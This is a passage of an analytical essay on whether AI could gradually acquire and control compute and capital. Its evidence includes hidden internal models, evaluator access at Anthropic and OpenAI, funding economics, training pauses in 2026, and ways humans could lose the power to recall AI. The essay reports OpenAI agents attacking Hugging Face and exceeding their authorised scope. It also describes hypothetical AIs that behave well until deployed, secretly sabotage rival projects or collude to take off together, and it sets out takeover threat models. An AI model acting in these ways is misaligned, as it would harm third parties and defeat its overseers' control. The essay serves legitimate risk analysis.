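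*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, centers on such a company, called OpenBrain. It sells AI agents and attracts enormous investment, but holds back a stronger model, Agent-2, and uses it to speed up the research that leads to Agent-3. When the public gets a smaller version of Agent-3, a much stronger successor is only months away. OpenBrain's secrecy is incomplete, since some US officials know about the work, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and a whistleblower later goes to the press. The scenario is fiction, so it can't show that any of this will happen, but it is a consistent story in which investors knowingly fund the whole project and the public still doesn't see the most important advances when they occur.

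In October 2026 the real OpenAI published work by a model it had not released. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, a single agent working from a single prompt produced nearly all of the results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot.

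These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and one family can contain several proofs of the same thing. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This check supports a result's logic but doesn't show that the result is new or important. The collection is still good evidence that the model was very capable at mathematics before the public could use it.

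Outsiders learned much less about how OpenAI made the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not give the model's name and, according to Scientific American, did not publish the prompts. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

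An earlier case gives some idea of the delay. According to Willison's blog (2026), OpenAI announced ten mathematical results on 1 August from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates Astra's release to early September. The public therefore had about a month's notice of the model's abilities, but only because OpenAI chose to announce the results early. The announcement does not show how long the company had known about those abilities.

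Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios, so OpenAI's internal model is not necessarily far ahead of its rivals' internal models. A company can hide a model from the public without having a large lead over the industry. Hanson's argument is about the lead over rivals, whereas the fourth premise of the argument for gradual provision is about what people in general can see. Close competition between companies would not necessarily keep people in control, either. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that even if many AI projects kept level and traded improvements, their AIs might reach a compromise among themselves and take off together, at humanity's expense.

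### What outsiders can see

A big data centre is hard to hide because it takes up land and needs a great deal of power, and its owners have to explain the spending to investors. Outsiders can test a released model but not one that stays inside the company, and they learn about the company's research methods only when it publishes them or somebody leaks them. Sarma and colleagues think that developers are best placed to track how far AI has automated AI research, and expect estimates from indirect signals to be far less reliable.

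METR's review of Anthropic shows how much those signals can miss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to internal data and staff during the review, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

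The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from using AI in the research. If so, someone watching only data centres and chip orders would have seen no sign of it.

Tests of released models alone would also have given an incomplete picture. METR's evidence included scores for three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. He also puts the acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*,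 although being on schedule for one part of a scenario is not much evidence for the rest.

Outsiders knew that something was happening at Anthropic, but they could not check how large it was. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had also published its own estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up when it described its Haiku 5.5 model.

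Infobae explains that METR's estimate may overstate the real improvement, because the index of test scores behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, and staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. A doubling of pace over a year is very far from a local explosion, and from the thousandfold gain a small project might need.

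Anthropic's own judgement was not an adequate substitute for outside access. In May METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research, and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little information about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

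Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have strengthened its security and internal monitoring by then. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' report in November and thought it looked as though they had. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data, so the disagreement need not mean that anyone was dishonest.

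The public can't settle the matter, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that describing them might show other developers how to go faster. If other companies could use Anthropic's methods, then useful discoveries do transfer between AI projects, as Hanson expected in the 2008 debate. But a company can also keep its discoveries secret while it continues to earn money, which weakens Hanson's argument about the disadvantages of isolation.

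### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company, with access to its staff and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. By late November Anthropic and OpenAI had both made arrangements, but on quite different terms.

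Anthropic's terms are more generous. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October, with desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories it set in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

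According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* questions the independence of the consulting firm Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

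OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study alignment (whether models do what they should) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

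The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. METR's assessment is smaller than the one it proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

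The terms leave Apollo some independence. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Zvi still thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Relations with OpenAI's own staff may be a further obstacle. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

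Such access can reveal what a company has missed. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But both companies' arrangements leave gaps in which an advance might go unnoticed. Anthropic generally doesn't share the architecture of its models with METR, though it says it will try to when the stakes justify it. OpenAI's first assessments are about alignment and safeguards, and none is explicitly about the pace of its research. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace came from a separate review that began well before the September pledges.

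### Steady funding and a hidden jump

The way these companies raise money doesn't rule out a hidden jump in ability. If an internal model suddenly became much better at AI research, outsiders might see no change in the company's construction or subscriptions. Hanson's argument gives good reason to doubt that a small project could get that far, because it would run short of money and of improvements made by others. The argument is much weaker against a company that has already grown large on resources people gave it voluntarily.

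Such a jump may still be unlikely. METR found a faster pace at Anthropic but did not report an abrupt leap. Rivals with similar internal models would probably shorten any lead, and a dramatic advance would be harder to hide at a company whose staff talk to evaluators.

Even so, premise 4 is too broad. It is reasonable to claim that spending, data centres and the use of AI across the economy are visible, but outsiders learn about the abilities of the best models and the methods behind them mostly when developers choose to disclose them. Steady funding gives little support to the premise's other claim, that the process is gradual, because it could also pay for an abrupt advance.

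## Whether investors and customers would supply compute and capital

A large developer can afford secret research only because people have already given it a lot of money. The second premise of the argument for gradual provision is that people will keep funding it, because AI becomes valuable before it becomes dangerous.

### How the money reaches a developer

A developer needs compute before it has anything to sell, so the first money usually comes from investors. They buy shares, and the company spends the cash on researchers and hardware. Investors who expect the shares to rise may accept years of losses. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had recently completed the first $11 billion of the round.

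Customers start paying once there is a product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs were therefore about two dollars for every dollar its customers paid, and it needed investors willing to cover much of the difference.

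When a developer agrees to rent computing power for several years, the cloud company builds data centres on the basis of that contract, often with borrowed money. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future revenue, with OpenAI and Meta among its customers, and planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to help pay for construction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together had signed cloud contracts worth nearly $1.7 trillion by the summer, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to 许's *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*. Such contracts make the supply of computing power harder to reverse, because the cloud company must repay its lenders even if the developer changes its mind. But a developer that loses money can meet its obligations only if investors and customers keep paying.

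Governments can buy AI services, subsidise hardware or build computing centres. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, though not only for AI chips. Public money matters partly because a government may pay for a system that will never earn a profit, such as one for defence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that the pressure to let AI make decisions is perhaps strongest in military uses.

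### How much buyers would want

Suppose, for example, that an hour of hardware costs $3, and that the nth hour is worth $12 divided by the square root of n to buyers. The first hour goes to the most valuable job and is worth $12. The fourth is worth $6, the ninth $4 and the sixteenth $3. Buyers stop at 16 hours, because the next one would be worth less than it costs.

Now suppose that each hour also causes other people $1 of expected harm, perhaps through a small chance that an agent will break into a stranger's computers. The full cost of an hour is then $4, and the efficient number of hours is 9. But the buyers don't pay the extra dollar, so they still buy 16. A tax of $1 an hour would cut their purchases to 9 hours, and so would a law that made them compensate the victims in full.

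If the AI becomes twice as useful, the nth hour is worth $24 divided by the square root of n. Buyers now want 64 hours, and their spending on hardware rises from $48 to $192. The efficient amount rises too, to 36 hours, but the excess grows from 7 hours to 28. This assumes that the harm stays at $1 an hour. If the more capable AI were also more dangerous, raising the expected harm to $5 an hour, the efficient amount would return to 9 hours, but buyers would still want 64.

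With these numbers, demand rises with the square of usefulness. A 5% improvement raises demand by about 10%, and a long run of such improvements would bring in an enormous amount of hardware without a jump. The square root is only an assumption, but smooth gains in usefulness would still produce smooth gains in demand, at a different rate, under any other curve without breaks.

However, an AI's usefulness might not rise smoothly with its ability. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, the economist Phil Trammell gives an example he heard from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Mishkin had to explain a point to Trammell by email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn the terms it chose before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. The AI saves no time here until it can do both tasks. If a lot of work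 is like this, demand could stay low for years while AI improves, then rise abruptly. People would then supply far more compute even though the AI's abilities had not jumped.

### What companies spent and earned in 2026

The best public measure of supply is capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as buildings and computers. In January 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a little over $640 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion, 77% more than the four firms had spent in 2025. By the end of October, their plans totaled $720 billion to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company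 xAI, and using the top of each company's range.

These totals overstate the growth in compute because some of the money is unrelated to AI and some of the increase paid for more expensive parts. Microsoft said in April that higher chip prices would add $25 billion to its spending for the year, and 许 attributes most of the $20 billion Amazon added to its spending plan in July to the price of memory chips.

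The companies used to pay for construction with cash from their existing businesses, but in 2026 this was no longer enough. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, counts Oracle with the original four and finds that the five spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, twice as much as a year earlier, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. This was the first time spending had exceeded operating cash in records going back to 2011. In the third quarter alone, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt and Alphabet raised about $41 billion from debt and share sales. Lenders and new shareholders are now paying for part of the expansion directly.

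Developers' revenue is also growing quickly. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly three times its revenue a year earlier, though Bloomberg warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The lower figure fits OpenAI's quarterly revenue much better, since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year.

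The two developers together earned about $27 billion in a quarter when the four largest spenders put more than $210 billion into capital projects. The comparison is rough, because a data centre lasts for years and the four companies have many other customers, but it suggests that much of the hardware exists because people expect AI to earn far more later.

So people do pay to expand AI. The premise is also that AI is valuable before it is dangerous, and the harms seen so far fit that order. By the end of June 2026, the four companies had spent more than $1.1 trillion since 2023, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Much worse harms may not follow the same order. Value and danger can also come from the same skill, since an agent that can find security flaws for its owner can exploit them in other people's systems.

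But the premise may not depend on this order as much as it seems to. In the example, buyers keep buying when the harm rises to $5 an hour, because someone else bears it. Investors might also keep paying after an AI had become dangerous if they expected other people to suffer most of the damage.

### RAND's model of autonomous agents

How large the incentive could become depends on what AI can eventually do. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do the work themselves, and more compute means more agents. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the unknown quantities.

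On average, Agent World's economy grew 5.8% a year and Tool World's grew 2.0%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with explosive growth raised the average gap, and the median gap was 2.6 points. In about 2% of runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead because the agents were inefficient and had too little compute.

As Sytsma says, the direction of the result is not surprising, because slow human population growth holds back only Tool World. The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can run. Sytsma has no direct evidence for this number and lets it vary by a factor of a thousand. The model also leaves out limits on energy.

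In Agent World, growth rose only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when they made up 90% or more, annual growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World. If that is even roughly right, countries that had already handed over part of their research to agents would have a strong incentive to hand over the rest.

Sytsma assumes that alignment succeeds, so the agents work reliably for people and cause no catastrophes. This assumption rules out the danger at issue in the argument about AI and power. The model supports the claim that autonomous AI would be extremely valuable if it were safe, but it doesn't show whether the value would arrive before the danger. Investors may still respond to the predicted growth, because they can make the same assumption whether or not it is true.

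Sytsma also calculates that safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to justify giving up Agent World, depending on how strongly people dislike risk. This is a low threshold if keeping Agent World carries a real chance of human extinction. But a society would have to make that choice collectively, and an individual firm deciding whether to rent more agents has little reason to forgo them.

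### Epoch AI's model of the best investment

Epoch AI's GATE model estimates how much the world ought to invest in AI. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. AI can then perform more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

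Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, about thirty times the $828 billion that Quiroz-Gutierrez counts for 2026. The planner would spend this much to bring about full automation sooner because workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do much of their work.

Real investors have reasons to spend less, since a company can't collect all the benefits of its research and nobody knows how much human work AI will be able to do. When Potlogea and Ho add versions of both problems to the model, the initial investment falls from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still far above anything observed. They can't explain the rest of the gap, and they accept that investors may see important mistakes in the model. They also consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027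 extremely unlikely. GATE is therefore poor evidence about how much people will invest, but it gives some reason to think that spending in 2026 is not close to a natural limit.

GATE also gives a reason to doubt that provision must be smooth. Its planner invests before AI earns much, because it expects large returns later. According to Epoch AI's announcement of the model, the planner immediately invests a fifth of world output in AI under the default settings. Real companies can't build data centres that fast, and the model includes some costs for trying. But companies also invest based on expectations, so a sudden change in investors' beliefs could move a lot of money even while AI improved steadily.

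The planner in GATE doesn't subtract the harm AI might do, though Potlogea and Ho say it has to be weighed against the benefits. Growiec and Prettner include human extinction in their model, and their planner pays large sums to reduce the risk. If the risk can't be brought to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. That preference can reverse if people's benefit from greater wealth has no limit, but even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. They also argue that competition forces firms to give AI more to do, even when the firms would rather keep some discretion. This fits the worked example, in which a planner would stop at 9 hours but the market goes on to 16.

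### Doubts about the returns

The sums may be large because investors are mistaken. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that only 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings. If most customers never earn anything from AI, some will presumably stop paying for it.

Investors had become nervous by the autumn. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Alphabet's shares had fallen almost 13% the day before, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase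 capital spending (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026).

Trammell gives another reason for doubt. Developers spend heavily on a better model, but a competitor soon produces an even better one and customers switch. AI could therefore be very useful to its buyers and still be a bad investment for the people who pay to develop it.

These are good reasons to expect that some investors will lose money. But voluntary provision requires only that enough people expect to gain, and in 2026 they still did. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies, of whom 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. The survey ran from May to July, before investors' doubts were at their worst, and planning spending is easier than approving it. Actual sales are better evidence. In July, *Analysis-AI investment boom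 puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) found that the big US cloud companies were starting to show returns on their AI investments. By October, revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was growing by 48%. But some cloud revenue comes from developers that are losing money, so rapid growth doesn't prove that the final customers are satisfied.

A crash would slow new construction, perhaps for years, but the existing machines would still work. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years. A cloud company with idle machines would probably lower its price, and at $2 an hour the buyers in the example would want 36 hours instead of 16. Some developers would go bankrupt, and the remaining ones could rent the bankrupt developers' hardware cheaply. The premise could therefore still hold after a crash, although total compute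 might stop growing.

### Chips and electricity

Demand can also exceed what suppliers can build. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply." Electricity may become a tighter limit. Sytsma cites an estimate by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times as much as in 2022.

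Suppose the AI in the worked example has become twice as useful, but only 25 hours of hardware are available. Buyers want 64 hours at $3 an hour, so they bid the price up to $4.80, where they want exactly 25. The hours go to the most valuable uses, and the owners earn $1.80 an hour more than before. The higher price gives them a reason to build more hardware, if they can get the chips and electricity.

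Shortages therefore count more against an AGI getting resources quickly than against it getting them at all. They may help the argument in one respect, because a data centre that takes two years to build can't give an AI a sudden increase in compute. But a company can reassign its existing hardware in an afternoon, for example from serving customers to research.

### What the pauses of 2026 mean for supply

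The developers themselves also held back compute. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

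In September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

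This is evidence against the idea that companies always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and competing with a rival that had higher sales, yet the people in charge chose to cut off the supply, giving up training time and a product launch.

But the August pauses ended within weeks. It is less clear how the September one ended. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine jobs such as processing invoices, but that release doesn't show that the company had resumed training its strongest models. By mid-November METR had agreed to study monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests OpenAI was at least preparing that run.

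Funding for the industry hardly changed. The four largest spenders planned to spend $720 billion to $745 billion as of July and $720 billion to $740 billion as of the end of October, a difference mainly due to Microsoft's late deliveries. Investors were still putting money into OpenAI in November. Its annualized revenue stopped growing in October and November. The shelved model may have contributed, but the company had also cut its prices aggressively.

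A pause of a few weeks is also much easier than a long one. OpenAI's suppliers could keep building, expecting the company to need the capacity soon. If OpenAI had stopped for a year, it would still have owed money on its contracts while competitors attracted its customers. The pauses of 2026 show that a developer can quickly withdraw compute from a particular model. They are much weaker evidence that the industry could withhold compute from AI for long, and the two August pauses suggest that supply tends to resume once the developer believes it has fixed the immediate problem.

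### Who receives the money

All of this money goes to companies and the people who run them. When investors buy shares in OpenAI, its managers decide how to spend the proceeds. When OpenAI rents processors from Oracle, the contract gives OpenAI the right to use them, and a model running on those processors has no claim to them. OpenAI could take compute away from its strongest models in September because it had kept control of that compute.

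The second premise therefore shows at most that people will pay for the expansion. The AI would gain power this way only if they also let it decide what the hardware runs or what the money buys.

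## Whether an AI would come to control the resources it uses

The third premise of the argument for gradual provision is that an AI will gain practical control of some resources. Whether this happens depends on which resources their owners can still take back.

### Three conditions of control

A company that buys chips to train an AI is spending resources on it, but people may still make every decision about those chips. An AI operates a resource if it decides how to use the resource on behalf of an owner who can take it back. For example, an agent might place a firm's advertisements while the marketing director can cancel its access. A resource is beyond recall if the owner can no longer take it back in practice. An AI could do a lot of damage with resources it only operates, but it would need some that are beyond recall to hold power over people for long.

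A resource can become hard to take back from an AI even if the contract never changes. Suppose a manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI. In the first year, the old buyers still work elsewhere in the firm, and taking the job back would cause a week of disruption. Ten years later, the buyers have retired, and the suppliers' AI systems negotiate too fast for any person to follow. Taking the job back would now close the factory for months. The manufacturer still has the right to switch the AI off, but would do so only in an emergency.

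Besides cost, a recall may fail because the owner doesn't notice that anything is wrong or can't find every copy of the system. The difficulty also depends on who attempts the recall. A firm that would go bankrupt if it alone stopped using AI might manage quite well if the law made its competitors stop too.

### Why an owner might let go

Sotala gives five reasons why people might release an AI voluntarily: economic benefit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. An owner who wants profit has a good reason to keep the ability to recall the AI, at least at first. Someone who thinks it is wrong to confine a mind may want to give up that ability permanently, and a terrorist may want nobody to have it. But such people can release only the systems they can get hold of, which will probably have much less compute than a large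 company's systems.

Sotala's example of desperation is a person who is otherwise close to death. Governments can be desperate too, for instance if they are losing a war, and they have far more to hand over.

In Sotala's scheme, an owner may be confident in an AI because they believe it isn't capable of serious harm or because they believe it has good values. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why either belief could be mistaken even after careful testing. Nobody will deploy a system that is obviously useless or disobedient, so the systems people deploy will be the ones that behaved well in tests. But tests can't cover everything a system will meet after deployment, and a system that gains from being deployed has a reason to behave well until it is deployed.

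Carlsmith compares developing advanced AI to breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people in a laboratory. The chimps would design vaccines and win elections for whoever rewarded them, but they would seize power if that brought them more food. He thinks it would become increasingly hard to leave them in the laboratory, because people who refused their help would lose to people who accepted it. He also points out that as more organisations become able to build such AI systems, the chance grows that at least one will be careless.

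In Sotala's other case, a company keeps an AI officially confined and lets it only give advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. In his example, Google takes increasingly questionable actions on the advice of a strategic AI adviser, and the AI's code secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a company had reached this point. If managers accept every recommendation, they may be obeying the AI or they may agree with it. The difference shows only when they disagree, which they will rarely do if the advice is very good. A company could find out by having managers reject some recommendations on purpose, but it would lose money each time the advice was right.

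### Two freight firms

Growiec and Prettner expect competition to force firms to hand over their decisions to AI. Whether it does depends largely on who bears the losses from the AI's mistakes.

Suppose both firms use the same AI to arrange shipments, and each shipment costs $15 before any mistakes. The AI makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 shipments, and each mistake does $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 a shipment. The fast firm lets the AI decide, while at the careful firm a person approves every decision. Approval costs $3 a shipment, including business lost through delay, and catches half of the mistakes.

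If the firms have to pay for only a fifth of the harm they cause, mistakes cost the fast firm $2 a shipment and the careful firm $1, which brings their total costs per shipment to $17 and $19. At a price of $20 both make a profit, and the careful firm can keep its approvals if its owners accept a smaller profit. But if the fast firm cuts its price to $18.50 and the careful firm has to match it, the careful firm loses 50 cents on every shipment. It must then drop the approvals, find customers who will pay more, or close.

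| Situation | Cost with approval | Cost without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firms pay a fifth of the harm | $19 | $17 |
| Firms pay all of the harm | $23 | $25 |
| Firms pay all of the harm, and the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes | $19 | $17 |

A law that makes firms pay for all the harm reverses the result, because approval costs $3 and now saves the firm $5. Insurers can have the same effect if they have to cover the full harm and know which firm checks its decisions, because they will then charge the fast firm at least $5 more per shipment. Customers can also protect the careful firm without a change in the law. A hospital might pay an extra $2.50 to have a person check a delivery of medicine, though most shippers of garden furniture probably wouldn't.

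Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and liability have kept standards high enough. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition always removes human approval. But liability works less well for disasters. A small freight firm whose mistake did a billion dollars of harm would go bankrupt and pay only a fraction of the damages.

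The last row of the table is more worrying for the long run. When the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes, the expected harm falls to $2 a shipment and approval saves only $1, so even a firm that pays for all the harm will drop approval. A person who sees one mistake in 5,000 decisions will probably stop looking carefully anyway. Growiec and Prettner add that people decide far more slowly than AI, so keeping them involved would hold back the whole economy. They doubt that such restraint could last, because someone could always gain by abandoning it.

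However, a firm could keep human approval for only the most dangerous shipments. Suppose that 2% of shipments, mostly chemicals and medicines, account for half of the remaining harm. Requiring approval for only those costs an average of 6 cents a shipment and prevents 50 cents of harm. A firm that pays for only a fifth of the harm would still save 10 cents, which is more than the approvals cost. Competition may therefore end human approval of routine decisions long before it ends approval of the most dangerous ones, if people can tell in advance which those are.

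The fast firm has also kept the power to switch the AI off tomorrow and hire people to arrange shipments, as long as such people are available.

### How people could lose the power of recall

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might stop being available for work. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes automation more necessary. They can stop investing before the AI is good enough to do the job. The paper also notes that employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people but face few equivalent costs when they use AI, which gives them another reason to choose AI.

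Their larger argument is that economies and governments serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this need has kept institutions tolerable, because nobody has seen what happens without it.

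If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage. A strike has no force when the employer can replace the strikers immediately. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens and can ignore them. Automating the police would also remove the officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one moves the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue. Companies enriched by AI could also spend some of their wealth on lobbying and advertising to prevent such measures.

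Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy does. This milder outcome would be easy to miss, since output and incomes would both be rising. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Because this account doesn't depend on a sudden gain in ability, it supports the weak conclusion and leaves the strong one open. But people can lose control without any particular AI gaining it. For example, thousands of systems might each follow their instructions while nobody could change the overall result. Or a few people might keep the power to recall their own AI systems while everyone else lost influence. In that case premise 3 would fail, though most people might be no better off.

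Growiec and Prettner expect power to become concentrated in AI. Software can be copied onto all the available hardware, so they think small differences between rival systems would grow until one system dominated. They also expect a takeover to be irreversible, because AI's abilities grow much faster than people's. They base both claims on reasoning about incentives and growth rates, and don't test either against cases in which people tried to take back control.

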